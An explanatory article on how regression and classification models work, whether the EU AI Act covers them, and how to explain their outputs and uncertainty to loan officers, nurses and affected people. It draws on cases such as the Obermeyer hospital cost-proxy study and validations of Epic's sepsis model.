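# Explaining Regression and Classification Models to the People Who Work With Them

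## What regression and classification models are and who works with them

Regression and classification models are formulas that predict something unknown about a case from a handful of known facts about it. A regression model predicts a quantity, such as how many nights a patient will stay in hospital. A classification model sorts cases into groups, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will not. (The names overlap in an unhelpful way. Logistic regression, the most familiar classification model, has "regression" in its name because it first calculates a quantity, a probability, and the sorting comes afterwards.)

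Loan officers, nurses, social workers and judges have worked with such models for years. Many see only a score on a screen and have to decide how far to rely on it. Statisticians and regulators often describe the models as self-explanatory because the whole calculation fits on one line, but whether that line is enough depends on the reader and what they want to know.

### From past cases to a formula

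A *feature* is one input to a model, such as a person's age or the number of payments they have missed; people outside statistics usually say "factor". The *target* is the outcome that the model predicts. To build a model, an analyst collects past cases in which both are on record. A lender might take its loans from five years ago and list what it knew about each borrower when they applied, along with whether they later defaulted (failed to repay). *Fitting* the model means finding the formula that best reproduces the recorded outcomes from the recorded features. The lender then applies that formula to applicants whose outcomes it doesn't know yet.

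The simplest such formula is a linear regression. It multiplies each feature by a number, its *weight* (statisticians say "coefficient"), and adds up the results. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, write it in the usual way, here without the error term:

predicted y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The x's are the features and the β's are their weights. The first term, β₀, is the intercept, which is the prediction when every feature is zero. Most software fits the weights by least squares. It squares the gap between the predicted and actual values for each past case, then chooses the weights that make the sum of these squares as small as possible.

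A weighted sum can come out at any value, so it will not do as a probability, which has to lie between 0 and 1. Logistic regression therefore puts the sum through one more step:

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A very negative z gives a probability close to 0, a z of zero gives exactly 0.5, and a large positive z gives a probability close to 1. Solving for z gives the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Gamblers call p/(1 − p) the odds, so z is called the *log-odds*. The weights of a logistic regression add up on this scale.

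The fitting differs too. The software picks the weights that make the recorded outcomes jointly most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If p is a past borrower's predicted probability of default, that borrower adds log p to a total if they defaulted and log(1 − p) if they repaid. The best weights are those that give the highest total. A borrower with a predicted probability of 0.40 adds about −0.92 if they defaulted and −0.51 if they repaid. A borrower who repaid despite a predicted probability of 0.99 adds about −4.6, so confident mistakes lower the total much more.

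The analyst still decides which features to offer, how to define the target and which past cases to include, though the available cases may be incomplete. A lender, for example, has no repayment records for applicants it turned away. But the fitting procedure, not the analyst, sets the weights from the data, and in ordinary use they stay fixed until someone fits the model again.

### A lender's model, worked through

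Take an invented lender whose logistic regression has two features:

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.8 × missed payments + 0.3 × tenths of the credit limit in use

An applicant has missed one payment and is using 60%, or six tenths, of their credit limit. Their log-odds of default are −3 + 0.8 + 1.8 = −0.4. The second step converts this to a probability of default of 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or about 0.40.

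That is a prediction, and the lender still needs a decision. It gets one from a *cut-off*, a value above which it treats applicants differently. This lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 0.30, so it refuses this applicant. Four cases side by side:

| Missed payments | Credit limit in use | Log-odds | Probability of default | Decision at a cut-off of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
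| 0 | 20% | −2.4 | 0.08 | Grant |
| 0 | 60% | −1.2 | 0.23 | Grant |
| 1 | 60% | −0.4 | 0.40 | Refuse |
| 2 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.60 | Refuse |

The lender sets the cut-off, which is not determined by fitting the model. A sensible lender bases it on what mistakes cost. If a repaid loan earns €300 and a default loses €700, lending to someone with default probability p earns (1 − p) × 300 − p × 700 on average, which is positive only when p is below 0.30. The lender would lose €100 on average by lending to the applicant at 0.40. If a default loses only €400, the break-even point rises to about 0.43, and the same applicant gets the loan with the same score from the same model. A refusal therefore depends on both the model's formula and the lender's business choice, and an explanation that mentions only the formula leaves out a choice the lender could have made differently.

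Other trades use the same weighted sum but change the last step. In motor insurance, an actuary may add up weighted values for a driver's age, annual mileage, region and type of car, and treat the sum as the logarithm of the expected number of claims. Statisticians call these models *generalised linear models*, or GLMs, a family that includes linear and logistic regression.

### Where people meet these models, and how often

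Credit scoring is the classic example. According to the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), traditional scoring models add up stable features such as income, debt ratio and payment history, using logistic regression or a similar method, to derive a probability of default. The invented lender's model is a small version of such a model.

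Heart surgeons use EuroSCORE II, a logistic regression that uses features such as age and kidney function to estimate a patient's risk of dying after a heart operation. Child-welfare screeners in Colorado, who decide which reports about a child to investigate, have used risk scores from a regression model. American judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see the Public Safety Assessment, a points score that researchers derived from past cases. It uses nine factors, including age at arrest and earlier failures to appear in court. Austria's public employment service designed a model to sort job-seekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work.

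It is harder to tell how common simple models still are, because the surveys ask about "AI" and a firm may not count its old scorecard as AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers the use cases reported by 118 firms. Gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees built one after another, made up 32% of them. Transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, made up 10%. The Bank mentions linear models only in a list of other notable types and gives no figure for them. Regression was still among the three most common methods in the Bank's 2022 survey, according to The Stack's *Insurers are leading the financial services world in machine learning*.

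The apparent steep decline may reflect the 2024 survey's definition of AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, under which a bank could reasonably leave logistic regression out of its answer. People close to credit and insurance describe simple models as the norm. Credit scores come predominantly from logistic regression, decision trees and similar techniques, according to the EBF's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), issued on behalf of the European financial industry. The German Association of Actuaries, in *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026), counts regression among actuaries' standard methods for the past three decades. Both groups were lobbying for an exemption from AI rules, which gave them reason to present their methods as old and ordinary. The European Central Bank (2026), which supervises banks, also calls GLMs well established and broadly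 used in banking, though it gives no percentage either.

The two pictures are consistent if the newer methods have spread mainly outside established banks' lending decisions. Cometa, in *Fintech and traditional banks*, describes roughly this split, in which traditional banks use logistic regression and scorecards while newer online lenders use tree-based models and neural networks. The safest reading is that simple models are still standard in credit scoring and insurance pricing but make up a modest share of what firms now report as AI.

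### Whether the law counts them as AI

What counts as AI has financial consequences in the European Union, because the EU's 2024 AI Act covers only "AI systems". The Act defines these as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission first published its interpretation of that definition in February 2025 and issued the formal text in July as *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

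Paragraph 42, the most disputed, exempts systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The banks read this as an exemption for regression itself. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reads it as exempting only systems for improving optimisation, so that regression used for anything else is still covered by the law.

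The text partly supports each side. Directly after the disputed phrase, the European Commission says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that long-established use is a sign of this, which favours the banks. A few paragraphs later, however, it describes basic data processing as work without learning or modelling at any stage, and a regression that got its weights from past cases has learned something. The Commission also exempts "simple prediction systems", but its examples only predict an average, such as using last week's mean temperature as tomorrow's forecast. A credit score does more because it differs from one applicant to the next.

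The German Association of Actuaries makes the fuller case for exemption. It argues that the system has no real autonomy because experts specify the equation, does not adapt because the weights stay fixed in use, and does not infer in the sense the law intends because every output follows reproducibly from a fixed formula. This describes actuarial practice fairly, but as a reading of the definition it conflicts with the Commission's own guidelines on all three points. Under the guidelines, a system that generates an output by itself from inputs a person typed in already has some independence, and adaptiveness is optional. The phrase "infers how to generate outputs" refers to building the system, which for a regression is when the weights are calculated from the data. The Commission's account of supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples and then handles new ones,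 would also fit the invented lender's model. If regression is outside the Act, that is almost entirely because of paragraph 42. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

A second option is to accept that regression may be AI but keep it off the list of high-risk uses, which carry heavy duties such as risk management, documentation, human oversight and registration. Credit scoring is on that list. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, describe the covered systems by their purpose, which is to evaluate whether a person is creditworthy, and the passage on credit names no type of model. In March, the European Central Bank had asked for an express exclusion of GLMs used in credit scoring. It argued that the strict rules exist because of opaque systems, and that a model with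 a small, stable set of weights is not opaque. The exclusion it requested would not cover regressions that form part of a larger AI system. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, followed on 10 July with its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). GAMs, or generalised additive models, are related to GLMs but allow curves in place of straight lines.

German banks and insurers, meanwhile, worry that the definition will be broadened. In April the German Banking Industry Committee wrote of indications that the Commission's AI Office might be reconsidering its interpretation and extending the definition to common statistical methods. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance*, so there is still time to argue. For now, whether the invented lender's model falls outside the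 Act or counts as a high-risk system depends on how one reads a single paragraph.

### What an explanation has to answer, and for whom

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as an interpretation of evidence about a model that answers a "why question" from the user. A regression's weights are evidence, and they become an explanation only when somebody interprets them. This is a reason to doubt the supervisors' argument, which assumes that seeing a calculation is enough to explain it. The right interpretation depends on the question, and people ask at least three different questions, often in the same words.

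The question "Why did this applicant get 0.40?" may be about *how the model calculates*. If so, the answer is that the model starts at −3, adds 0.8 for the missed payment and 1.8 for the credit in use, and converts the total to a probability. For a model this small, that answer is complete, and anyone with a calculator can check it.

The question may instead be about the world, such as whether missed payments lead to default or both follow from something else, like losing a job. The formula cannot answer this because it records only which features went together with default in one lender's archive. It can even get the shape of the pattern wrong, as an example from Salih and Wang shows. Hotel bookings in a tourist city rise with the temperature up to a point, then fall when it gets too hot. A linear regression still fits a straight line, so its single weight for temperature describes tourists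 poorly even though it is calculated correctly. Salih and Wang also point out that statisticians use regression to study how features and outcomes are associated, while in machine learning it is used to predict an outcome.

Or the question may be *what to do in this case*. The loan officer wants to know whether to refuse, offer a smaller loan or ask for a payslip. That depends on the cut-off, the consequences of a mistake and anything the officer knows that the model does not include. For example, if the missed payment was the bank's own error, refusing the loan would be wrong even though the model's arithmetic is correct.

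Standard tools mostly address the first question. The most popular explanation method in the Bank of England survey, at 72%, was feature importance, which ranks the inputs by how much they contribute to a model's predictions. A loan officer who reads such a ranking as a list of the causes of default has misunderstood it, because it only shows which inputs the model's predictions depend on.

The right explanation also depends on who is asking. The *user* relies on the model to make a decision, and the *affected person* is the person the decision is about. In one example in the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, a credit agency runs the scoring system and passes the score to another company, which decides about a loan or a tenancy. That company is the user, although it doesn't run the model, and the applicant may never deal with the agency. In another example,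 a system flags applications for sickness benefit as possibly fraudulent and a human case handler takes over. The case handler needs to know how much weight to give the flag as evidence, while the claimant needs to know what was wrong with the application and how to correct or contest it.

For the affected person, "what to do" therefore means something different than it does for the user. Salih and Wang's example is a client who wants to know which information in a mortgage application made it weak. A list of weights would not tell the client much, though it might satisfy the bank's statisticians. The German Association of Actuaries calls its models traceable but adds that actuaries train for years to apply them, which limits that claim to people with the training. The user may also be poorly placed to pass an explanation on. In the Bank of England's survey, 46% of firms reported only a partial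 understanding of the AI they use, largely because they had bought models from outside suppliers.

Rizzo and colleagues distinguish between *faithful* explanations, which accurately describe how the model reached its output, and *plausible* ones, which convince the person who hears them. People who receive an explanation can easily confuse the two. If the lender told its refused applicant that the missed payment was the reason, the applicant would probably believe it, since people expect lenders to care about missed payments. But the credit in use added 1.8 to the log-odds and the missed payment only 0.8. The loan officer can look up these figures, but the applicant has never seen the formula and can't check them.

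## Saying what the output means and how uncertain it is

The invented lender's applicant has a predicted probability of default of 0.40. Anyone explaining how the model reached that number must first say what counts as default. The lender's archive might define it as a payment 90 days overdue within two years of the loan. That definition includes a borrower who catches up on day 95 but excludes one who stops paying in the third year. Because the model learned to predict the event as recorded, a loan officer who reads the score as the chance of never getting the money back is slightly wrong.

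### The recorded outcome and the one people care about

The gap is small for the lender but can be large for a hospital. Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use models to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used model at a large academic hospital. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of patients above the 55th to consider the programme.

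The score's stated purpose was to measure how much care a patient would need, but the model predicted how much the patient would cost in the following year. It used the previous year's claims, including age, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race.

The score predicted cost well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney results at the same score, so differences in which diagnoses doctors recorded don't fully explain the gap.

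Both findings can hold because annual spending on Black patients was $1,801 lower than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical obstacles, such as transport and work demands, and to how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore ranks a Black patient below an equally ill White one. The researchers simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

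They then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients and changed only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
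| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

They are about equally accurate by the usual measures, yet the Black share nearly doubles from top to bottom. Seeing the formula would not have helped, because a nurse could follow every step of the arithmetic and still mistake a forecast of spending for a measure of illness.

Doctors' judgement did not make up for it either. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. That difference is small enough to be chance. Changing the target helped far more. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. The new target reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

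The new target is also a stand-in, because hospitals want to know who would *benefit* from the programme and assume that the sickest patients would benefit most. An honest description of the original score would have been "patients in this group cost about $35,000 in the following year". That is less striking than "high risk", but it would lead a nurse to ask why a very ill patient might have low costs.

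### The spread around a prediction

A regression that predicts a quantity gives one number, and actual outcomes scatter around it. Analysts usually report how closely the model fits as R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors ÷ variance of the outcome)

Variance is in squared units, which makes R² sound better than the predictions are. A square root brings it back to the units that people use:

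typical error = √(1 − R²) × standard deviation of the outcome

The standard deviation is the usual measure of how far values lie from their average. If a model has an R² of 0.82, its typical error is about 42% of the outcome's standard deviation, because √(1 − 0.82) is about 0.42. Saying that the model "explains 82% of the variance" makes the error sound smaller than that.

Suppose the outcome is nights in hospital, with a standard deviation of 5. The typical error is then about 2.1 nights. If the errors follow a bell curve, a patient with a predicted stay of 6 nights has about a 95% chance of staying between 2 and 10. The upper limit should probably be higher, because a few real stays are very long. At an R² of 0.50, the typical error is 71% of the standard deviation. A model needs an R² of 0.75 to halve the error of guessing the average for every patient.

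All this assumes that the R² holds for new cases, and it often doesn't. *Illusions in Regression Analysis* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an exercise with 31 observations and 30 candidate features, all taken from a book of random numbers. Routine methods for picking features and dropping outliers still produced a model with eight features and an R² of 0.85. An analyst should therefore report the error on cases not used to fit the model.

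The spread of outcomes is also different from uncertainty about the weights. A weight is estimated from a limited sample, so software reports its *standard error* or a *confidence interval*, which is a range of values for the weight that are compatible with the data. With a hundred times as many cases, the standard error shrinks to about a tenth, but the spread of individual outcomes stays the same, because patients with identical records still go home on different days. Someone deciding about a single case needs to know the spread, but most regression tables report standard errors.

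### How experts read the uncertainty

Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, tested whether experts notice the difference. They invited 3,013 academic economists around the world to take a survey, and 257 completed it. Each economist saw a model that linked a costly choice, X, to a payoff, Y. In one version the formula was Y = 0.32 + 1.001X, fitted to 1,000 cases, with an R² of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.033 for the weight. The survey told them to treat the model as a very good description of reality. It then asked, in substance:

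1. What is the smallest X that gives a 95% chance of a positive payoff?
2. What is the smallest X that gives a 95% chance of a higher payoff than someone with an X of zero?
3. If X is 1, what is the chance that the payoff is above 0.936, the lower end of the weight's confidence interval?
4. If X is 1, what is the chance that the payoff is above 1.001, the weight itself?

The payoff has a standard deviation of 40.78, so the typical error is √0.5 × 40.78, or about 29. On a bell curve, 95% of outcomes lie above a point 1.645 typical errors below the prediction. For a 95% chance of a payoff above zero, the predicted payoff must therefore be at least 1.645 × 29, or about 48, which requires an X of about 47. The second answer is about 67, because chance affects both people and the typical error of the difference between them is 41. At an X of 1, the predicted payoff is only 1.3. With a typical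 error of 29, the chance of beating 0.936 is 51% and the chance of beating 1.001 is 50%.

Most economists who saw the usual regression table were far off. To the first question, 72% gave an X below 10, and many thought any small positive amount would do. An X of 10 gives a 64% chance of a positive payoff. The table gives the share of seriously wrong answers under each form of presentation:

| What the economists saw | R² | Question 1: X below 10 | Question 2: X below 10 | Question 3: above 80% |
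|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression table | 0.50 | 72% | 68% | 60% |
| Regression table | 0.25 | 67% | 70% | 63% |
| Table, scatter plot and typical error | 0.50 | 61% | 67% | 63% |
| Table, scatter plot and typical error | 0.25 | 41% | 47% | 49% |
| Scatter plot only | 0.50 | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Scatter plot only | 0.25 | 7% | 15% | 7% |

Between 84% and 93% of respondents answered the fourth question correctly. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because a reader who considers only the uncertainty in the weight would also give the correct answer, 50%. That reader would also think a payoff above 0.936 almost certain, as most respondents did in question 3. Halving the R² raised the model's typical error from 29 to 51, but it hardly changed the answers of respondents who saw only the table.

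Economists who saw only the scatter plot complained that they had too little information, but they made far fewer mistakes than those who saw the table, and finished in about six minutes rather than ten or more. *The illusion of predictability* (2012), the published version, says in its abstract that adding graphs to the table did not help. This slightly overstates the result, because with an R² of 0.25, the extra material cut errors on the first question from 67% to 41%.

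Seniority and frequent use of regression made no clear difference. Between 51% and 64% of specialists in statistics, finance and econometrics answered correctly, compared with 35% overall in the versions that included a table.

Soyer and Hogarth themselves raise the objections that only 9% of those invited finished the survey, nobody was paid, and economists rarely face such questions in their journals. They reply that every economist had the necessary data and unlimited time, but admit they do not know whether those who answered were typical. The low response rate makes the exact percentages doubtful. It explains the gap between tables and graphs less well, because the researchers assigned the versions in rotation down an alphabetical list. Even so, people who opened the graph-only survey were somewhat more likely to finish it.

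Samuels (2012), in *A closer look at "How economists get tripped up by statistics"*, recalculated the first answer and asked whether the 5% risk should all lie on one side. Splitting it between unusually low and unusually high payoffs raises the answer from 47 to 56. The question concerns only payoffs below zero, so 47 seems right, but an answer below 10 is too low under either calculation.

In his commentary, Armstrong accepts the findings and also wants software to report accuracy on unseen cases by default and to put a warning label beside the traditional statistics. He repeats the common advice to replace significance tests with confidence intervals, citing an experiment in which 95% of researchers who thought in terms of intervals read the results correctly, compared with 40% of those who relied on significance.

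Later experiments complicate that advice, because a confidence interval around an average can be very narrow even when individuals vary widely. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020) compared such intervals with *prediction intervals*, which show the range of individual outcomes. Participants who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and would pay more for it. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reported three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Even these groups overestimated effects when graphs showed only the uncertainty in the average, but they were more accurate when graphs also showed the variation in individual outcomes.

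Stating a prediction and its uncertainty in plain terms is more practical than removing the statistics. A nurse planning beds can use a predicted stay of "about 6 nights, most likely between 2 and 10", but has little use for the standard error of one of the model's weights.

### Cut-offs and false alarms

A classification model needs no separate range for the outcome, because the probability already expresses the uncertainty. The applicant at 0.40 will either default or repay, and if the model is well *calibrated* (its probabilities match the observed frequencies), about 40 of every 100 applicants with that score will default. Once an organisation applies a cut-off, though, the user may see only a flag and not the probability.

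In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 2% have a condition (the *base rate*). A test is positive for 80% of the patients with the condition (its *sensitivity*) and negative for 90% of those without it (its *specificity*).

| | Has the condition | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 flagged patients, 160 (14%) are ill. This share is the *positive predictive value*. The other 980 flags are false alarms, and the test misses 40 ill patients.

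The 160 ill patients who get a flag are 80% of the ill and 14% of the flagged, so a flagged patient has a 14% chance of being ill. It is easy to mistake the 80% for that chance, because "80% of ill patients get a flag" and "80% of flagged patients are ill" differ only in word order. Suppliers also tend to advertise the sensitivity, here 80%, while the 14% depends on how common the condition is in a particular hospital. And a nurse responding to an alert is thinking about one patient, not the 9,800 healthy people who produce most of the alerts. If 20% of patients were ill, the same test would flag 1,600 ill patients and 800 healthy ones, and two-thirds of flagged patients would be ill.

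Soyer and Hogarth cite a 2007 review in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues found that doctors, lawyers and judges also mishandle statistical information in ways that harm other people. Stating results as counts helps because it keeps the base rate visible. "Of every 100 patients we flag, 14 have the condition" is hard to mistake for the share of patients with the condition who are flagged.

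Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Suppose a higher cut-off lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 97%. The test then flags 120 ill patients and 294 healthy ones, so 29% of the flagged patients are ill, but it misses 80 ill patients, up from 40. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many alerts the staff can check.

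### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals tolerate many false alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn staff early. The first version was a logistic regression that used the same fixed weights everywhere. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, more than half of American hospitals use Epic's tool.

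In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, using about 38,500 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, 7% of them with sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan's cut-off, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. That works out to nearly 7,000 patients with an alert, about 840 of whom had sepsis, so a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having it. The model missed some 1,700 other patients with sepsis.

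Part of the discrepancy came from what the model was trained to predict. University of Michigan researchers explain in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic trained it to predict sepsis at the point when clinicians recognised it. Clinicians miss some cases, and a model can do well on that target by detecting signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis. The validation used a definition closer to the one American health authorities use and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

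A later study of 77,582 patients by Kamran and colleagues examined the timing more closely. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* reports an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. HealthITAnalytics reports that accuracy was about 53% when the model used only data from before a blood culture was ordered. A blood culture order usually means that a doctor already suspects a serious infection, so an alert that a nurse took for a second opinion may often have reflected a colleague's suspicion.

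Some other hospitals had results like Michigan's, but performance varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across validations of the first version. TechTarget reports that researchers at Northwell Health, who reviewed outside tests of Epic's models published up to August 2025, found a mean AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, where warnings are most needed.

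Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees instead of a regression, each hospital trains it on its own patients, and it predicts sepsis as defined by a published clinical definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is much better than Michigan's 0.63, but the studies differ in their patients and methods, so the gap is not an exact measure of the improvement. But in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi judged the new version's performance to be moderate. They found that its accuracy and warning time varied considerably with the definition of sepsis.

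Both studies still found many false alarms. A model with a high AUC can raise many of them because AUC measures how often an ill patient scores higher than a healthy one, regardless of how many healthy patients there are. The invented test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have an AUC of about 0.93 if the scores of ill and healthy patients followed bell curves of equal width. That is higher than the AUC at the best of the four health systems, yet 86% of the test's flags were wrong. Hospitals that have moved to the second version still have to tell staff how often an alert is right on their own wards.

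### Probability, rank, scale or colour

Designers also choose how to show a score to the user. Suppose the 500 highest-scoring of the 10,000 patients include 100 with the condition. A screen could show the score of a patient in that group of 500 as a 20% probability, as above the 95th percentile, as 20 on a scale of 1 to 20, or in red. All four are accurate, but users are likely to react to them very differently.

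A percentile shows how a patient's risk ranks against other patients' but not how large it is. Three per cent of patients lie above the 97th percentile whether the population is healthy or very ill. The cost model's users saw ranks like these, with no reminder that they were based on dollars. A scale of 1 to 20 has the same weakness if each step holds a twentieth of the cases. It can also mislead, because 20 out of 20 looks like certainty even when four in five patients with that score are well. Child-welfare screeners who worked with risk scores have been unsure what the scores meant.

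Colour bands are quick to read but discard most of the information. If red starts at 0.30, patients at 0.29 and 0.31 look different, while patients at 0.31 and 0.90 look the same. The cutoffs also reflect someone's decision about which scores are concerning, and users may mistake that decision for a result from the model.

Probabilities keep the most information, but people misread them too. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026) reviews earlier work on how patients understand risk. Lay readers find probabilities, conditional probabilities and relative risks confusing. People agree to a treatment more readily when they see its effect in relative terms, and "twice the average risk" sounds alarming even when it means 4% against 2%. Readers generally understand tables and pictographs (rows of small figures with some shaded) better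 than other displays, though they tend to prefer bar charts. Pictographs can also make them overestimate a risk. In an eye-tracking study, participants looked at both numbers and verbal risk labels and remembered them to some extent, but neither changed their existing beliefs about their risk much.

Ngai and colleagues also tested a diabetes-risk display on 15 people. It showed a person's estimated risk beside the population average, with a chart of the factors behind it. Participants often understood the display better than they first thought they did, but unclear terms and ambiguous descriptions of risk made it harder to understand. Most participants were young acquaintances of the researchers, and they read sample data as if it were their own, so the study is weak evidence of how a worried patient would cope.

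Cautious wording is a weak substitute for numbers. In the trial *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, readers judged a drug's benefit about the same whether the text said that studies had shown an effect or only given an indication of one. When the text listed three sources of uncertainty instead of two, the share of readers who thought the drug possibly beneficial fell modestly, from 56% to 47%.

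## Reading the weights of a linear regression

A nurse who knows what a predicted stay of 6 nights means will probably also want to know which facts about the patient led to it. In a linear regression, the weights seem to give the answer. Take an invented hospital with this model:

predicted nights = 1 + 0.04 × age + 0.5 × number of medicines

A 70-year-old who takes four medicines has a predicted stay of 1 + 2.8 + 2 = 5.8 nights. The usual reading of the 0.5 weight is that one more medicine adds half a night to the prediction, all else equal. This always describes the arithmetic correctly, but people usually read more into a weight, and the extra meaning depends on assumptions that real data often violate.

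### One more unit, all else equal

Carlin and Moreno‐Betancur (2025), in *On the Uses and Abuses of Regression Models*, define a weight as the difference in the average outcome between people who differ by one unit on a feature and match on any other features in the model. The definition compares different patients, not one patient before and after a change. A doctor therefore can't infer from the 0.5 whether prescribing a fifth medicine would lengthen the stay, and a useful medicine might shorten it.

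The size of a weight depends on the unit in which its feature is measured. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, imagine a cancer model that gives a tumour's size in square millimetres a weight of 0.3 and its percentage growth a weight of 0.5, so growth looks more important. If the analyst measures size in square centimetres instead, its weight becomes 30 and the order reverses, although every prediction stays the same. Features therefore can't be ranked by their raw weights. Huber and colleagues also argue that a sum of size, shape and growth has no medical meaning and so explains nothing, but that goes too far, since a doctor can judge a score by its results.

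Analysts often get around the problem by *standardising* each feature, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The weight then refers to a change of one standard deviation. Salih and Wang object that this removes the natural units, so the user can no longer tell what one more year or one more medicine does. A standardised weight also depends on who is in the data:

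standardised weight = weight × standard deviation of the feature ÷ standard deviation of the target

Suppose the number of nights patients spend in hospital has a standard deviation of 5. In a general hospital where patients' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, standardizing changes the weight of 0.04 nights per year of age to 0.16. On a geriatric ward where ages have a standard deviation of 5 years, the standardized weight is 0.04. Age looks a quarter as important on the ward, although each year of age adds 0.04 nights to the prediction in both places.

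A simpler remedy is to pick a unit that people can picture. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* (Jones, Barnett and Vagenas, 2025) gives the example of blood pressure that rises by 1.03 points per year of age, or 10.3 points per decade. In the same study, statisticians checked 95 health papers from 2019 that used linear regression. Of these, 81% reported the weights and 58% gave some measure of uncertainty, but only 23% directly interpreted the size of a weight.

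Holding all else equal can also be impossible. Carlin and Moreno‐Betancur return to an old study of 180 young children, for which Carlin had modelled kidney length from four features: whether the kidney was infected, the child's age in months, age squared and age cubed. The weight on infection means that infected kidneys were 4.1 mm longer on average than uninfected ones at the same age. The three weights on age have no separate meanings, because no child can get a month older while their squared age stays the same. A reader has to take the three terms together, most easily as a curve of length against age. A lender that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income has a similar problem, since an applicant's income can't rise with the ratio unchanged unless their debt rises too.

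### When the relationships are curved

A single weight describes a straight line, so it fits poorly when hotel bookings rise and then fall with the temperature. Kunievsky (2025) shows in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* that, with one feature, the weight is a weighted average of the slopes along the curve. Slopes near the feature's mean count most, and those at its extremes hardly count. A weight near zero may therefore be the average of a steep rise and a steep fall.

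With several features, a feature's weight is still an average of slopes if that feature has a straight-line relationship with the *other features*. If that relationship is curved, and the outcome's relationship with the features is curved too, the weight can include part of another feature's effect.

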